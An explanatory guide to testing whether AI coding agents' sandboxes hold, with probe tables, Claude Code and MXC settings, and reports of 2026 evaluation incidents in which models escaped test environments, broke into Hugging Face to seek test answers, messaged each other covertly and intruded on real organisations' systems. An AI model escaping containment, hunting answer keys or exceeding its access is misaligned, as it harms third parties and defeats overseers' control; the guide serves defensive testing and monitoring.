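| Create an empty file in the home folder | "Operation not permitted" on a Mac, or typically "Read-only file system" on Linux | The sandbox is off or didn't start, or a setting allows writing there |
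| Read a fake key stored beside the real SSH keys | An error, with none of the fake key's text | The read rule doesn't cover that folder, or the agent used a tool outside the sandbox |
| Contact an unlisted host, such as example.com | A prompt, which the developer declines, or a refusal | A setting or earlier approval allows the host, or nothing enforces the list |
| Read a marker word that the developer has copied to the clipboard | The word doesn't appear | The agent can read whatever the user copies, including passwords |

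The fake key should contain an invented sentence, because the harness may send the model's provider whatever a failed boundary reveals.

The developer should first check that each action the sandbox is meant to block succeeds in an ordinary terminal. Otherwise a mistyped path or an offline host could look like a working boundary. The developer also needs to see the error itself, because the agent's report that it "couldn't read the key" may only mean that the model declined to try. A refusal doesn't show whether the sandbox would have blocked the attempt, and the model may try next time.

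Checking a network rule in Claude Code takes two tests. When a program that uses the sandbox's proxy tries to reach a host that isn't allowed, the user should see a prompt or the proxy should refuse the connection. A program that ignores the proxy, such as the network tool ping, should fail to connect even to an allowed host. If ping succeeds, it can reach the network directly, and the list of allowed hosts can't restrict it.

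The expected result for the clipboard depends on the product. The marker word should never appear in one of Microsoft's session containers, which have their own clipboard, but in an MXC process container the result depends on the policy. Anthropic says only that clipboard programs can fail inside Claude Code's sandbox, which is more a compatibility note than a promise of protection. Claude Code's own command for copying text to the clipboard works from outside the sandbox.

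The fake-key probe is worth repeating with every tool that can open files, since the sandbox covers commands but not Claude Code's file-reading tool.

### When Claude Code's sandbox doesn't start

Anthropic recommends the home-folder probe for checking Claude Code's sandbox. The user asks Claude to run `touch ~/sandbox-probe`, which tries to create an empty file. Typing the command at Claude Code's own shell prompt doesn't test the sandbox, because commands typed there usually run outside it. If Claude offers to retry the failed command without the sandbox, the user should decline.

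If the file appears even though the policy blocks writing to the home folder, the user should delete it and open the sandbox panel to see whether the sandbox is on and has everything it needs. macOS includes Seatbelt, but Linux needs two extra packages, Bubblewrap and socat. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, a default security rule also stops Bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it uses to isolate commands. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside WSL2.

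By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if a required package is missing or the system is unsupported. The same settings file could therefore confine the agent on the developer's Mac but not on a colleague's Windows laptop. The setting `failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit at startup if the sandbox is unavailable. Anyone who relies on the sandbox should turn this setting on, especially for unattended work, where nobody would notice that the sandbox is missing.

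The setting doesn't cover commands deliberately exempted from the sandbox. Anthropic suggests checking an exemption by asking Claude, in Manual mode, to run a matching command that changes something. The approval prompt should then be titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)". If a developer sees that title unexpectedly, either an exemption is too broad or a retry is on that should be off.

### MXC's three modes

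MXC can also help a developer find out what a task needs. Clubic describes three modes.

| Mode | What happens to a forbidden action | Does MXC record the attempt in its report? |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Windows blocks it | No |
| Learning | Windows blocks it | Yes |
| Permissive | It goes ahead, unless another Windows protection stops it | Yes |

Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) describes the modes the same way and says administrators can see what the agent needed from the record in learning mode.

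For the package installation, learning mode is the safer place to start. But npm may stop at the first refusal, so each report may show only one missing folder. Permissive mode can reveal all the missing folders in a single run, but it gives the agent the access that the policy was meant to block. It should be run on a spare machine with a copy of the project and no real credentials.

A report of attempted access can also include access the task doesn't require. If a package's install script tries to read the browser's cookies, that attempt appears in the report alongside npm's cache folder. A developer who approves every entry would let the script read the cookies, so each entry needs a reason connected to the task.

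The last run before real work should use enforcement mode and repeat the probes. A policy left in permissive mode loads normally and lets the installation succeed, so only attempting a forbidden action shows that the policy isn't blocking anything. If a container doesn't produce these reports, the developer has to rely on error messages and probes.

### A separate account that could see its owner's files

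McEachen & Co.'s *Your AI Agent Has Read Access to Every File on Your Computer* describes a boundary that looked sound until the agent's owner tested it. The owner installed OpenClaw on a Mac Mini bought for it and gave it a separate account without administrator rights. The only problem OpenClaw's built-in security audit found was that the firewall was off.

The owner then switched to the agent's account, tried to list the files in the personal home folder, and succeeded. According to the article, the agent's account had been able to read, but not change, documents, downloads and files synced from OneDrive since the installation.

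The audit examined OpenClaw's configuration, not the permissions that macOS applied to other people's folders, so it wasn't wrong about what it checked. The cause is uncertain. The owner notes that recent versions of macOS usually lock folders such as Documents, but that the home folder itself may still be open to other accounts and cloud folders don't always have the same protection. The OneDrive setup or another quirk of this Mac may have been responsible.

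The evidence is one person's report about one computer. The test showed only that the agent's account could list the folder's contents, not that it could open every file. Trying to open a fake document in each important folder would have shown whether the agent could read files there. Still, file names alone can reveal private information, and the owner had created the account to prevent any such access.

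The fix was one command, run from the owner's account, that removed everyone else's access to the home folder:

```
chmod 700 /Users/yourusername
```

The owner switched back to the agent's account, tried again and got "Permission denied". The article says the command breaks nothing, but it also closes the Public folder inside the home folder, which some people use to share files with other accounts. The owner now recommends running the command before installing the agent. That order is better because no agent is present to exploit a failure during the test.

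### Two companies' evaluations in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered in July 2026 that models in cybersecurity tests had reached real systems outside the tests. In each case, the actual boundary differed from the one the company thought was in place. Anthropic reported a milder case in October.

| Evaluation | Boundary the company assumed | Boundary that existed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym tests | No internet access except through an internal package service, and no contact between agents on separate tasks | The package service had its own internet connection, and flaws in it opened that connection to the models. Agents could also leave each other messages there |
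| Anthropic's tests with an outside partner | No internet access | An open internet connection |
| An Anthropic test with a practice form | The model would use a practice copy | The real government form was also within reach |

In tests run without the safeguards on its public products, OpenAI asked models to break into software. According to OpenAI (2026), the models could use the network only to install packages, through a service that fetched them from public registries and kept copies. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers.

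OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company had tested and validated the sandbox. The sandbox would probably also have passed a probe like the one in the table, because a direct connection to an unlisted host should have failed. The weakness was in the one service that the policy allowed. In the menu repair, the agent can similarly reach a proxy that can reach the internet. A company that runs its own registry can lower this risk by disconnecting the registry from the internet once it holds the approved packages, so that a flaw in it doesn't give the agent a route to the internet.

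OpenAI also had an early warning in late May, when an internal team saw disallowed internet access. On 5 July, after the package service failed, the security team opened an incident. It closed a known weakness and later rebuilt the service. The cybersecurity tests resumed, and by 8 July agents had regained internet access by another route. Repeating an old test after a repair shows whether the old problem is gone, but it can miss a new one in the same place.

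Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompt told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner, Irregular. Claude had instructions to break into a fictional target. Across six runs, it broke into the systems of three real organisations instead.

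One attempt to contact an outside host from inside the test environment would have revealed the open connection. Anthropic lists checking every internet route beforehand among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. The earliest incident dates from April, but the company didn't find it until late July. The two affected organisations it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything.

Anthropic found the six runs by reviewing 141,006 in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Incidents were so rare that a sample of past runs would probably have included none. A boundary can be missing for months without visible harm, so a direct test is better evidence than a history without incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports on a later and much larger search, which traced the cases to evaluations built by the same partner.

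The prompt's false statement that the model had no internet access may have made matters worse. Claude mistook real systems for part of the exercise, and in one case a model correctly suspected that it was on the real internet but then convinced itself otherwise. Anthropic now advises evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". That instruction remains useful if the boundary fails, and it does not give the model a false premise that could lead it to misread what it finds.

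In the milder case, an unreleased research model submitted a real government form. Search Engine Journal reports that the practice copy had failed to load or the model had accidentally closed it. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that Anthropic later dropped some of its public evaluations, moved others offline and rebuilt others so that their tasks don't reach live websites.

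These incidents show that a company with expert staff can be wrong about its own sandbox. They don't show how often an ordinary coding agent would leave its boundary, because the July tests used models without their usual safeguards and rewarded breaking in. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions, the models' tendency to compromise the company's infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100.

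Permitted actions are worth testing as carefully as forbidden ones, because agents that can't finish a task often look for another way. Anthropic tells evaluators to confirm that a task is possible for this reason. In the OpenAI incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages to each other were among the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had solved before. If the policy blocks npm's registry, the agent asked to install the menu package has a similar reason to look elsewhere.

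### What a test before launch can't show

A successful probe shows only that one action failed by one route on one computer at one time. It can't rule out unknown flaws, which OpenAI's sandbox had despite being validated.

The boundary can also change after the test. When a Claude Code user answers a network prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", the host stays allowed in later sessions. An update can also change the effect of settings that nobody has touched. Before version 2.1.285, for example, a project's settings could turn retries outside the sandbox back on after the user had turned them off. Since that version, the user's choice has taken precedence. This change made the program safer, but a developer who had tested only the older version would be wrong about the boundary. Testing by hand after every update is tedious, so a team with many agents should automate the probes.

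Probes are also of little use for predicting what harm an agent might do within its permitted access. They can show that the agent can't read the SSH key, but not that it will leave the price list alone while it repairs the menu.

Anthropic and OpenAI therefore began monitoring agents while they work. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It now also uses a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

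OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are now expected to pause the activity. The estimate is OpenAI's own and concerns an incident it had already studied closely, so a new kind of failure might take longer to detect.

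Some failures appear only when someone tries to cause them. Anthropic asks its evaluation partners to tell the model to look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration, try to escape, and stop and report if it succeeds. The test has to run without internet access and under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. It suits a specialist laboratory, but the developer with one website should keep to harmless probes, because an agent that escaped would gain access to the developer's own computer.

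### What administrators and outside auditors can check

A developer's test covers only that developer's computer. A company's administrator can apply the same basic protections on every developer's computer with managed settings, which the company delivers to each machine or through its Claude account. Anthropic's example sets `enabled`, `failIfUnavailable` and `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to the same values as the project file above.

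Developers can't override these settings, because each has a single value and Claude Code uses the company's. When a setting is a list, Claude Code normally combines the company's list with the developer's, so a developer can add readable folders or allowed hosts. Administrators can lock those two lists, but not the list of commands exempt from the sandbox. To check whether the boundary holds, administrators therefore have to run probes on developers' machines with their personal settings in place, not just on a clean test computer.

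Administrators also have to plan for systems that can't run the sandbox. Deploying these settings to every employee will stop Claude Code from starting on native Windows. Anthropic suggests deploying them only to Macs and Linux machines, or moving Windows users to WSL2 or a container. A company that exempts Windows users has to protect them another way.

Until Microsoft releases the Intune policies it has promised for MXC, administrators can at least use a fake file to test which of an agent's actions run inside a container.

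An outside auditor is most useful where two organisations share responsibility, because each may assume the other has checked. Anthropic wrote the prompt and Irregular supplied the environment, and neither knew the machines were online. Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to checking the configuration before each evaluation. A company that hires a contractor to run its agents could require the same check in the contract and ask for the recorded results.

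The outside reviews of the July incidents came after the damage and don't certify the rebuilt sandboxes, though such reviews can correct a company's account of its own failure. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI confirm what its models had done, while the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report. Anthropic planned a METR review with access to all the transcripts.

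To check whether an agent's boundary holds, an auditor needs access to the running system as well as the policy documents. The Mac Mini's built-in audit shows how little a review of settings can reveal. The auditor should work from the agent's own account, choose some tests the company hasn't seen, and report which versions and routes the tests covered.
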